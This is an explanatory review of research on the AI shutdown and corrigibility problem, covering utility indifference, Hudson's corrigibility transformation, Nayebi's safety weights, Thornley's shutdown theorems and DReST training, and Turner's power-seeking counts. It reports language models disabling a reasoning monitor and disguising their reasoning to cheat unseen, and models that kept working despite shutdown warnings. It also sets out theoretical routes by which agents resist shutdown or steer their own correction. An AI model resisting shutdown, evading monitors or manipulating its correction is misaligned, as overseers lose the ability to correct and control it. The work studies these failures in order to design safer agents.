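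Fixing the probability that the agent assigns to the button being pressed doesn't work. An agent that gives the unpressed position a weight of 75%, whatever the real chance, will buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. With that commitment in place, it acts as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

The agent can also go wrong without affecting the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes an agent whose *U*N counts paperclips. The agent can take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. It takes the bet even if the chance of a press is 99%, because it considers only the case in which it wins.

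The correction cancels *U*S as well as *U*N, so the agent would also accept a bet that gains it a paperclip if it stays on and makes its shutdown dangerous if it doesn't. This is a problem even if the lost paperclips aren't a real loss, given that *U*N is supposed to stop mattering once somebody presses the button.

### Why four options are enough for a contradiction

*An Impossibility Proof* shows that the trouble with bets isn't peculiar to this correction term. It considers two conditions on an agent with a utility function *U* and an event it should be indifferent to, such as shutdown:

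- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.
- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

An agent that violates the first condition may give up utility to change the chance of shutdown. One that violates the second fails to pursue *U* even when its choice has no effect on that chance. The proof uses a story about a courier and two countries at war, but its numbers work equally well for an agent that can look safe or dangerous to its programmers and bet on whether they will shut it down:

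| Option | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed | Chance of pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous, bet on staying on | 1.0 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, bet on shutdown | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Look safe, bet on shutdown | 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Look safe, bet on staying on | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

The sane-bets condition requires an agent that looks dangerous to bet on shutdown, and one that looks safe to bet on staying on. Weak indifference requires an agent that bets on shutdown to look safe, because looking safe is then better by 0.1 whether or not anyone presses the button. For the same reason, an agent that bets on staying on should look dangerous. These four preferences form a cycle, so the agent always prefers another option to the one it picks. A similar cycle exists for any utility function that doesn't assign the same value to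 every outcome.

The contradiction needs at least four options. With two, the conditions agree, because if the chance of the event is the same for both options and one is better in both cases, that option also has the higher expected utility. With three, a circle of preferences would need both conditions, since neither can produce one alone. If two of the three preferences came from sane bets, all three options would make the event equally likely, and the conditions would agree. If two came from weak indifference, they would imply a preference between the first and last options, which the third preference would have to reverse, and the two-option case rules that out. A designer could therefore test an agent on any two or three options and find that it satisfied both conditions.

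Soares and colleagues' agent satisfies weak indifference but not sane bets. It ranks the options by the "not pressed" column alone, so it chooses to look dangerous and bet on staying on, a bet it loses nine times out of ten. An ordinary maximiser of *U* chooses either of the two options worth 0.8, so it satisfies sane bets but not weak indifference.

The sane-bets condition may not be desirable for a corrigible agent. In a comment on the proof, a reader describes an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful trials or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Both make shutdown very unlikely, and the virus works faster, so the condition favours the virus. The condition depends only on how likely shutdown is, not on whether the AI made it unlikely by tampering with people. *An Impossibility Proof* concludes only that a solution must violate one of the conditions, and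 recommends looking for agents that do so in limited and harmless ways.

### Blocking one route and leaving another

A simpler response to an agent that resists shutdown is to block its means of resisting. This works if it has only one. Suppose shutdown would reduce an agent's utility by 10, and it has three ways to avoid shutdown, which would reduce its utility by 1, 2 and 4. If the designer blocks the first, the agent uses the second, and if the designer blocks both, it uses the third. Blocking works only once every remaining way would reduce the agent's utility by at least 10, and the designer is unlikely to know all the ways when the agent has many possible actions.

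Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for a way that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Compensating the agent too late leaves a similar loophole. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version of indifference that compensates the agent with what it would expect to receive once it has reached the point where somebody can press the button. The agent may still avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent without a button.

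*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with an example in which blocking one way of avoiding shutdown leads an AI to use another. The AI can leave its off switch plugged in or unplug it before doing its task. In either case, it also chooses whether to obey a request to stop. Suppose the task is worth 10, unplugging the switch reduces this by 1, and the human will ask the AI to stop. The AI then does best by leaving the switch plugged in and ignoring the request. If the designer makes ignoring requests impossible, the AI unplugs the switch.

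Hudson's solution is to leave the easiest route open and remove the reason to use it. Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects updates to the agent's goal, including shutdown, and one that accepts them. The agent really can reject updates, at no cost. The designer then scores both versions by what the original goal would expect from the rejecting one, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

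*R*(*s*, *a*, accept) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, reject) + δ,

*R*(*s*, *a*, reject) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, reject).

Here *Q* is the expected total of present and future reward under the original goal for taking action *a* in state *s*. The new agent cares only about its immediate score, though this score already includes the future value of the action. With δ = 0.5, the example becomes:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
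|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept requests | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug first, reject requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug first, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent leaves the switch plugged in because unplugging it would waste effort when the agent could reject requests without penalty. It then accepts requests because of the bonus. This guarantee still holds when the agent has more actions, as long as every way of disabling the switch reduces the payoff, and nobody has to list those ways.

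Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an action that prevents updates without extra effort, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel takes effort. An action that disrupts the channel and saves effort is worse. If the shortest path across a room snaps the switch's cable and raises the value of the task to 11, the transformed agent takes it. The goal is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, because the agent would have taken the path even if nobody could ever change its goal.

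Bets on shutdown also remain a problem. Suppose the agent can take a bet that wins one paperclip if it is never shut down and loses a million if it is. The agent evaluates the bet as if it will reject every shutdown request, so it expects to win and takes the bet. It then accepts the next request and loses a million paperclips.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible if the goal is "basic", meaning that it places no intrinsic value on avoiding updates. Until the first update request, the transformed agent also performs as well as the original would, provided that its environment doesn't respond differently to an agent with a different goal. Hudson must also assume that the designer can specify which update requests are proper.

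To cover successors, Hudson lets each agent reject updates to all the agents it creates, and penalises a known set of actions that create incorrigible ones, which again requires a list. Hudson points out that the more useful incorrigible successors are, the harder the agent will try to create one through an action that isn't technically in the set.

In Hudson's first experiment, a small neural network steers an agent across a grid to a goal. On the way, the agent crosses a tile that sends a proper shutdown request 90% of the time. The agent can accept or reject the request, or prevent it by first pressing a button that disables the tile. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. With no other source of shutdown active, a standard agent rejected the request in 55 runs and accepted it in 5. An agent that couldn't reject requests disabled the tile in 51 runs and accepted only one request.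 The transformed agent never rejected a request or disabled the tile, and it shut down in 59 runs, about as often as the tile sent a request. When the tile was off, the transformed agent always reached the goal.

In the second experiment, agents collect fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggers a request to change the agent's goal. On the grid with the most fruit, standard agents rejected about 95% of requests. Agents that couldn't reject requests avoided the supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces on average compared with 7.82. The transformed agents accepted about 98% of requests. In both experiments, agents that couldn't reject updates found another way to avoid them, as in the unplugging example. But the grids offered few other ways to avoid updates, so the results don't test the claim that the number of ways doesn't matter.

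A later version of the paper adds a test in which language models had to cheat on coding problems without being caught by a monitor of their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so on 87.5% of problems, GLM-5-Turbo on all of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable it, but not to actually do so, and the rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%. The drop could be simple obedience. More interestingly, Kimi-K2.5 also went from disguising its reasoning 46.6% of the time to 0.2%, though the new instruction didn't mention disguise.

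### Ranking safety above the task

A designer can make the task matter less than obedience instead of balancing shutdown against the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five utilities and adds them up with weights that fall steeply enough for the safety terms to outweigh the task. From highest weight to lowest, the utilities reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, sending only true messages, preserving what could be achieved later (a version of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task.

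If the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, the weights could be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The first term is −1 if the agent acts without approval and +1 if it waits, so with a weight of 10, acting scores 20 less than waiting on that term. Acting could gain at most 19 from truthfulness, impact and the task together, so the agent waits.

Nayebi proves that in one round, an agent with suitable weights always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, regardless of what it and the human know or how many mistakes the human makes. This covers Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, where the best arrangement was for the assistant to run legacy code without asking. Nayebi's agent would ask every time because the designer rewards deferring, not because it expects to learn anything. Asking every time lowers the average payoff from 7/4 to 1.

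In the one-round theorem, the agent can take its only task action, propose it, or switch off. The multi-round version allows any finite set of task actions, but the human can still only approve the proposed action or shut the agent down. The agent will always ask, but its owner may have to approve a poor way of cleaning the oven because the only alternative is shutdown.

Extending the theorem to several rounds, even without adding options, also limits how much the agent can care about the future. The extended theorem requires each safety margin to exceed the most that all later rounds could add to the agent's utility. By Nayebi's definitions, the smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, while the later rounds could add more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, where γ is the discount factor. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so each round must count for less than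 a ninth as much as the one before. Nayebi's bound on the chance of a violation also grows quickly with the number of rounds, and for ten rounds with γ = 0.1 it contains a factor of about 1.1 billion.

Adding options can also shrink the smallest impact penalty, and the weight on impact has to be large enough for even that penalty to outweigh the task. This weight must be more than 4 times the weight on the task if the smallest penalty is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times if it is 0.001. A finite set of actions always has a smallest penalty, but in a continuous set the penalties can get arbitrarily close to zero, and then no finite weight is enough. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to fixed steps or ignoring those below a threshold. Ignoring small penalties would let the agent take any action whose impact falls just under the threshold.

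Designers also have to specify in advance which states count as shutdown, how to test whether the switch works, what makes each message true, and which later goals the agent should preserve. They must define the task utility and the impact penalty for every action, and ensure that any agent the system creates inherits all five utilities. Nayebi lists continuous and combinatorial actions, which arise in controlling robots and writing code, among the unsolved problems.

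## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Utility indifference has to balance shutdown against continued operation for every action the agent might take. An agent that didn't rank the two against each other wouldn't need this balancing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training such agents as a way around three theorems about agents that can rank everything.

### Three theorems about the button

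Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. The three actions differ only in how likely they make a press. According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will always try to prevent a press. An agent with the opposite preference will always try to cause one. The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

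- Its preference between two lotteries (sets of outcomes with probabilities attached) doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.
- It predicts what it would get or choose one step later, and judges its present actions accordingly.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what happens as a result.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes it is indifferent between.
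- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.

The theorem would not apply to an agent that had no preference between a press and no press. The Second Theorem shows that this will rarely happen if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If its preferences are also transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, even a slight improvement to one of two options it is indifferent between makes it prefer that one.

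In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from zero to five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, which gives 36 pairs of one early-shutdown outcome and one late-shutdown outcome. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer at each shutdown time, it can be indifferent between the two outcomes in at most six pairs. In each of the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

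The First Theorem assumes that interfering uses no resources. The Third Theorem covers agents that have to give something up to interfere. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of which options are available, and that the agent is indifferent between courses with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. Such an agent will sometimes accept less utility now to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. For example, a useful agent should be patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts in the second step to discovering 50 in the first. But if it is indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

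A designer could try training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley objects, as Soares and colleagues did to penalties for deception, that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it was trained against, and still make threats or build a decoy button. Thornley therefore looks for a solution that gives up completeness.

### Gaps and ties

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action with the same shutdown time. The agent should prefer five facts to four if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but have no preference between any two courses with different shutdown times. Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them.

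An agent can lack a preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, which makes its preferences incomplete. Adding a small bonus to one option helps distinguish the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two identical cups of coffee will take the one that comes with a free biscuit. Someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided if the law job paid slightly more.

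Suppose a research robot can discover four facts before an early shutdown (S4), five facts before an early shutdown (S5), or nine facts before a late one (L9). It always chooses S5 over S4, and it chooses randomly between S4 and L9. If it were indifferent between S4 and L9, the extra fact in S5 would make it always choose S5 over L9. If it instead has a preferential gap between them, it still chooses randomly between S5 and L9.

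These pairwise choices don't determine what the robot does when all three options are available. It can't pick an option at least as good as every other, because there isn't one. Thornley adds a condition called Maximality, which says that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and that it chooses randomly among the rest. This rules out S4 and leaves S5 and L9. With the same preferences, the robot would sometimes choose S4 if L9 were the only alternative, but never chooses it when S5 is also available.

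Maximality doesn't specify the probabilities, and these matter if the question is how often the robot accepts early shutdown. It might give every remaining option the same chance, or first choose a length at random and then a best course of that length:

| Menu | Remaining options | Chance of early shutdown, options equally likely | Chance of early shutdown, lengths equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
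| S4, L9 | S4, L9 | 50% | 50% |
| S4, S5, L9 | S5, L9 | 50% | 50% |
| S5, L9, one more equally good long course | all three | 33% | 50% |
| S5, L9, nine more equally good long courses | all eleven | 9% | 50% |
| S5, L9, a still longer course | all three | 33% | 33% |

Adding a worse course of action of the same length does not change how likely the robot is to accept early shutdown. Adding equally good long courses makes early shutdown less likely if the robot randomises over options. Adding more possible lengths makes it less likely whether the robot randomises over options or over lengths. A robot that accepts early shutdown half the time in a two-option test may therefore rarely accept it when it has many ways to keep working.

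### From random choice to allowing shutdown

Even a 50% chance of resisting shutdown would be a poor safety property. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't face a choice between known run lengths, because it can't be certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it should assign some probability to every possible length, so it always chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths.

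The argument then depends on a principle that an ice cream shop can illustrate. Suppose the shop spins a wheel to choose each customer's flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference about when it is shut down shouldn't give anything up to make one shutdown time more likely. Under the resulting condition, which Thornley calls Neutrality, the agent always chooses one option over another if the first is at least as good given each possible shutdown time and better given at least one.

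For example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length.

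Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether the agent should accept a loss if shutdown is early in return for a gain if it is late, as with an investment. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent scores each option by a weighted sum of its expected utilities given each possible shutdown time. The weights are fixed, so the agent ignores how its choice affects the probabilities of those times. With equal weights, it would choose an investment that yields nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late over taking $1 immediately. The investment scores 3, while the immediate dollar scores 2 because the agent has it in both cases.

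Giving early and late shutdown equal weight avoids one problem with utility indifference, because the agent refuses a bet that wins one paperclip if it stays on and loses a million if it is shut down. But the agent still ignores the real odds. It would accept a bet that wins two paperclips if shutdown is early and loses one if shutdown is late, even if early shutdown had only a 1% chance.

A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will make another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. On average, working honestly earns $100 and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because it gets an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about theft.

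### The cost-of-resistance assumption

Neutrality compares two options, while a real agent may have thousands. To extend the guarantee, Thornley assumes that for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is some way of allowing it that is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. Then for each way of resisting, the agent prefers some way of allowing shutdown. By Maximality, it never resists, however many options it has.

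This extends a two-option result, and the reasoning is plausible. Resisting shutdown takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could usually use for its goals. Hudson's transformation needs a similar assumption, that every way of disabling the switch reduces the payoff.

Adding a way of allowing shutdown can only make the assumption easier to meet, since it might be better than a way of resisting that no existing option beat. But adding a way of resisting can break the assumption, because one exception is enough. If each of 100 ways of resisting independently had a 1% chance of being an exception, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Real exceptions won't be independent, because the argument about resources covers most ways of resisting at once, but a designer still can't establish the assumption by checking only a few.

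One possible exception is a way of resisting shutdown that gives the agent exactly as much as allowing shutdown would, for each length of time it might run before shutdown. The agent has no reason to avoid it. If the agent has nine such ways of resisting and one way of allowing shutdown, and is equally likely to choose each option, it resists 90% of the time.

An agent can also block its shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, the best place for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button. The agent uses no extra resources to block the button, so it couldn't save any by building elsewhere. Thornley suggests installing several independent buttons, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

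A third kind of exception arises when surviving an attempt to resist shutdown would be evidence that the agent is more powerful than it thought. Suppose an agent that resists and survives would conclude that it can make 10 paperclips. Resisting is then worth 0 if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late, while allowing shutdown is worth 1 and 3. If early and late shutdown get equal weight, resisting totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ resists. This lowers the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 10%.

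Thornley expects that such an agent would usually have a third option, a feeble attempt. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so this option yields 0 or 11 paperclips. The agent prefers it to the serious attempt, and the chance of early shutdown is now 89.99%. The extra option makes the agent much safer. But the agent picks the feeble attempt because it yields more paperclips at a given length, not because it is ineffective. If there were also an effective method that used few resources, the agent might use that instead.

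Commitments made in advance are also a problem, as they were for the agent that built an arm to press its button after an unlucky coin toss. In a similar example from Thornley, an agent can build a robot before a coin toss that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss goes well. The robot doesn't affect the coin, but it makes the good result more common among the cases in which the agent runs for longer. If the favourable toss is worth $3, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ with equal weights builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley points out that such commitments use resources and that people can make them more expensive. Whether this is enough depends on the cheapest method available, as it does with direct resistance.

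### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training agents to have these preferences, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). They used it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. An agent plays the same grid many times, and on its *i*th run it receives

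λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

for collecting a coin of value *c*. Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect at that length. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one, apart from the discount. The discount then makes repetition less rewarding. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short length three times running, a fourth perfect short run earns 0.85, while a perfect long run earns 1.17.

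Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Each grid has a default shutdown time and a button that delays it. They used Shannon entropy to measure how randomly the agents chose between episode lengths. For two lengths, it runs from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (an even split). They also measured usefulness, the share of available coins the agent collects given the length it chose.

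On new grids, agents trained with an ordinary reward had an entropy of zero, while agents trained with DReST had an entropy of 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. An agent that chooses one length about 79% of the time has an entropy of 0.75. The DReST agents were also 11% more useful with one algorithm and 18% more useful with the other. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

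The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports fine-tuning two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt describes a task and offers a better and a worse result for both a short and a long course of action. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long course fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost never chose the worse result at either length.

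A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower quality to influence when they were shut down, since the training prompts had never involved uncertain shutdown times. In one example, a model is writing a speech for a mayor. If it does nothing to influence shutdown, it has a 60% chance of early shutdown, and the speech will score 4 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores fall to 3 and 8. Doing so would raise the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but would violate Neutrality.

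| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The training generalised beyond random choice, since both models moved towards the option that Neutrality requires and ended with a probability of influencing shutdown well below 50%. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and a Qwen model that sampled its answers would still influence shutdown on about 30% of these prompts. Llama's reluctance to influence shutdown also spread further than intended, to cases where doing so improved the score at both lengths.

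When Qwen could influence shutdown at no cost, it was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. The number of ways to resist could matter most in this case, but each prompt in the main test offered only one way to influence shutdown and one way to leave it alone. The results therefore support Neutrality for pairs of options, but extending it to large menus still depends on Maximality and the cost-of-resistance assumption.

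### Trades that leave the agent worse off

An agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited even if its preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose the research robot has S5, the short course with five facts. Someone offers to swap it for L9, and then offers to swap L9 for S4. The robot has no preference in either trade, so if it accepts each with probability one half, it has a 25% chance of ending up with S4, which is worse than S5. This requires a third option and a second trade, because with only S5 and L9, no sequence of swaps could leave the robot with something it likes less.

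Thornley replies that the agent can follow a plan that accounts for the options it has already turned down. After trading S5 for L9, it would always keep L9 when offered S4. This prevents the loss, but the agent has to remember more as the number of trades grows. Also, somebody who saw only the second choice would conclude that the agent preferred the later shutdown.

Neutral agents can reverse their preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with the same third lottery, which exposes them to other exploitative trades. An agent might change its own preferences to avoid this exploitation. Thornley accepts that this is a concern, but expects self-modification to be difficult and to take significant resources. A neutral agent would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, and people would probably notice it easily.

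The ordinary reward taught the grid agents to choose the same length every time, so further training of this kind might well undo what DReST had taught and close the gaps. The preferences also might not hold in unfamiliar situations. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that instilling them robustly might be as hard as aligning an agent with human preferences, in which case they would be a poor failsafe. Thornley hypothesizes that they are easier to instill because they are simple and trainers can easily observe which length an agent chose.

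### A dispute about the problem itself

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether the theorems show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. The First Theorem concerns an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds on the pavement and still prefer to drop it when told. Similarly, an agent could conclude from a shutdown request that carrying on would be harmful, or it might simply care about respecting the request. In the second case, the agent cares whether it has tried to interfere, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

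The paper gives some evidence that requests affect whether models comply with shutdown. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models kept solving problems despite a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of trials. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

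This is a good objection to treating the First Theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to Thornley's proposal, which is meant as a failsafe for agents that don't care what people ask them to do. The remaining disagreement is about how likely such agents are, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is right that the theorems don't settle it.

The paper also objects that the failsafe reduces performance too much. On a grid where pressing the delay button lets an agent collect far more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins it would gain. The usefulness measure misses this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Thornley can reply that agents in the real world would be uncertain about when they will be shut down, so they would choose by Neutrality+ rather than at random. They could then make long-term investments, but they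 still wouldn't give anything up to keep working, even when their owners wanted them to. In the theft example, this reduces average earnings from $100 to $3.

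## How the share of goals that permit correction shrinks as outcomes multiply

Utility indifference and Thornley's proposal both aim to give an agent an unusual kind of goal. The researcher Alexander Turner asked how unusual an agent's goal must be for the agent to let people correct it. In Turner's model, the answer depends on how many outcomes the agent could bring about if nobody corrected it.

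### The correction environment

Turner's agent acts for ten steps and gets a reward for the state it is in at the end. There are three states, A, B and C, and the agent starts in B. If it begins by disabling correction, it can finish in any of the three states. If it begins with any other action, people replace its policy with one that goes to A.

Suppose the reward can depend on whether people corrected the agent. The four possible endings are then A after correction, and A, B or C without it. Any four different rewards, such as 7, 4, 2 and 0, can be assigned to these endings in 24 ways. The agent allows correction only if corrected A gets the highest reward, which happens in 6 of the 24. If two endings tie for the highest reward, corrected A can't be better than all the others. So whatever the four rewards are, allowing correction is strictly best in at most a quarter of their permutations.

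With *n* states there are *n* + 1 endings, and a single highest reward goes to the corrected one in 1/(*n* + 1) of the permutations:

| States the agent can reach by disabling correction | Largest share of permutations in which allowing correction is strictly best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 3 | 1/4 (25%) |
| 10 | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 100 | 1/101 (1.0%) |

The top row is the two-option version, with one corrected ending and one uncorrected ending. About half of goals permit correction here, and somebody who studied only that row might conclude that the same is true in general. The share declines because the number of endings grows. The extra steps only give the agent time to reach those endings, so an agent that chose once from a menu of *n* + 1 endings would produce the same table.

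Now suppose the reward depends only on the final state, so that A is worth the same with or without correction. Allowing correction is then never strictly better than disabling it, because the agent could disable correction and go to A anyway. The two are equally good only when A has the highest reward, which happens in 1/*n* of the permutations. Turner gives 1/*n* as an upper bound for every reward function, but this holds only if there is a single best state. If *k* states tie for best, the share is *k*/*n*, so an agent that values all states equally always finds correction acceptable.

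An agent with a single best state accepts correction to A only if it would have gone to A anyway. Turner notes that the correction then adds nothing, although people want to be able to correct an agent because they may have given it the wrong goal.

These shares come from counting permutations, so they are exact. To forecast agents' behavior from them, we must also assume that agents choose whatever brings the highest reward and that every permutation of their rewards is equally likely.

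A larger share of goals that favour correction wouldn't necessarily mean more safety. Suppose the agent can influence what people correct it to, and can reach any of *m* corrected endings this way, while *n* endings are uncorrected. If one ending is best, the share of permutations that favour correction is *m*/(*m* + *n*). With ten uncorrected endings, the share rises from 9% when *m* is 1 to 50% when *m* is 10. The extra agents accept correction because they can manipulate people into choosing the correction they want.

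### Willingness to accept any correction

People may want to send the agent to B or C instead of A, so Turner also asks whether any reward would make it accept every correction. If the reward depends only on the final state, an agent willing to be sent to either A or B must value them equally, because it must value each at least as much as the other. With more states, an agent that accepts every correction must value all of them equally, so it has no reason to do anything in particular.

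Suppose the reward instead depends on correction, with every corrected ending worth 1 and every uncorrected ending worth 0. The agent then strictly prefers to accept any correction, but it would also manipulate people into correcting it if they would otherwise leave it alone. To remove the incentive to manipulate, the designer has to make each state worth the same with and without correction, which leads back to the previous case.

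No reward over final states makes an agent strictly willing to accept every correction without also making it seek correction. An expected-utility maximiser ranks final states the same way whatever people would do by default. But a corrigible agent would have to prefer a corrected final state when people are about to correct it, and only then. Soares and colleagues faced the same dilemma when they gave shutdown a fixed utility, and Thornley's First Theorem covers a more general version.

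### Rewards for how the agent gets there

The designer could instead base the reward on the agent's whole history. For example, the agent could get its usual reward for the final state and lose 100 if it ever disabled correction. It would then accept correction to any state, as long as the rewards for any two states differed by less than 100. It would also have no reason to provoke a correction, since it could go to its favourite state by itself. Turner's result also doesn't cover rewards that change with the environment, as in attainable utility preservation.

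The count also changes when rewards depend on histories. Suppose the agent picks one of four actions at each of the ten steps, including those after correction, when its actions no longer have any effect. There are 4¹⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about a million, and a quarter of them begin by disabling correction. If every sequence can have a different reward and a single sequence is best, three quarters of the permutations favour allowing correction, however many states there are.

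Rewards over histories are too permissive, because for any behaviour, even always disabling correction, some such reward makes it optimal. Most of these rewards also assign different values to sequences of actions with identical effects. The penalty of 100 works because the model has a single action called "disable". With many possible actions, the designer would have to define everything that counts as disabling correction, which is the problem Soares and colleagues saw in penalties for deception. Turner considers such a penalty a patch and not a deep solution. It may still be necessary, since rewards over final states can't prevent the agent from disabling correction.

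### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove more general theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take any reward function and consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. They say that one action tends to be optimal compared with another if it is optimal in at least as many of these permutations. The proofs pair permutations. If the agent has at least as many options after going right as after going left, then swapping some rewards turns each permutation that favours going left into a different one that favours going right.

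Consequently, if an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time and could stay in a given state forever, then for at least half of the permutations it does at least as well by ending up elsewhere. Shutdown is usually modelled as a state the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player that dies immediately is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player that stays alive can reach thousands of other endings.

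Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting each permutation once is a choice, since designers are more likely to specify some permutations than others. They also say their theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that agents tend to enter it. Similarly, if a corrected agent could choose among 30 ways of counting sheep and an uncorrected one among 10 other states, 75% of the permutations with a single best ending would favour correction.

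Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers can avoid the danger by telling them about it. If agents would see that all its states are much the same, we can't predict what they will do by counting states. The second possibility is more plausible for any goal people are likely to give an agent. An agent with a goal in the outside world would still have more ways to pursue it after disabling correction, and counting sheep wouldn't help. But this argument depends on what the goal is about, which plays no part in the permutations.

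### From permutations to trained agents

The most important objection is that nobody gives an agent its goal by shuffling rewards. Thorstad considers a person who could help an old lady cross the street, which they value at 1, or rob her, which they value at −100. Swapping the two values would turn this person into a robber, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added as options, only a quarter of the permutations favour helping, but the person is no more dangerous than before.

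This is right about the inference from the count, and Hudson's transformation shows that rare goals can be easy to construct. But the analogy with the old lady assumes that training shapes an agent's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a decent person's, and whether it does is an empirical question.

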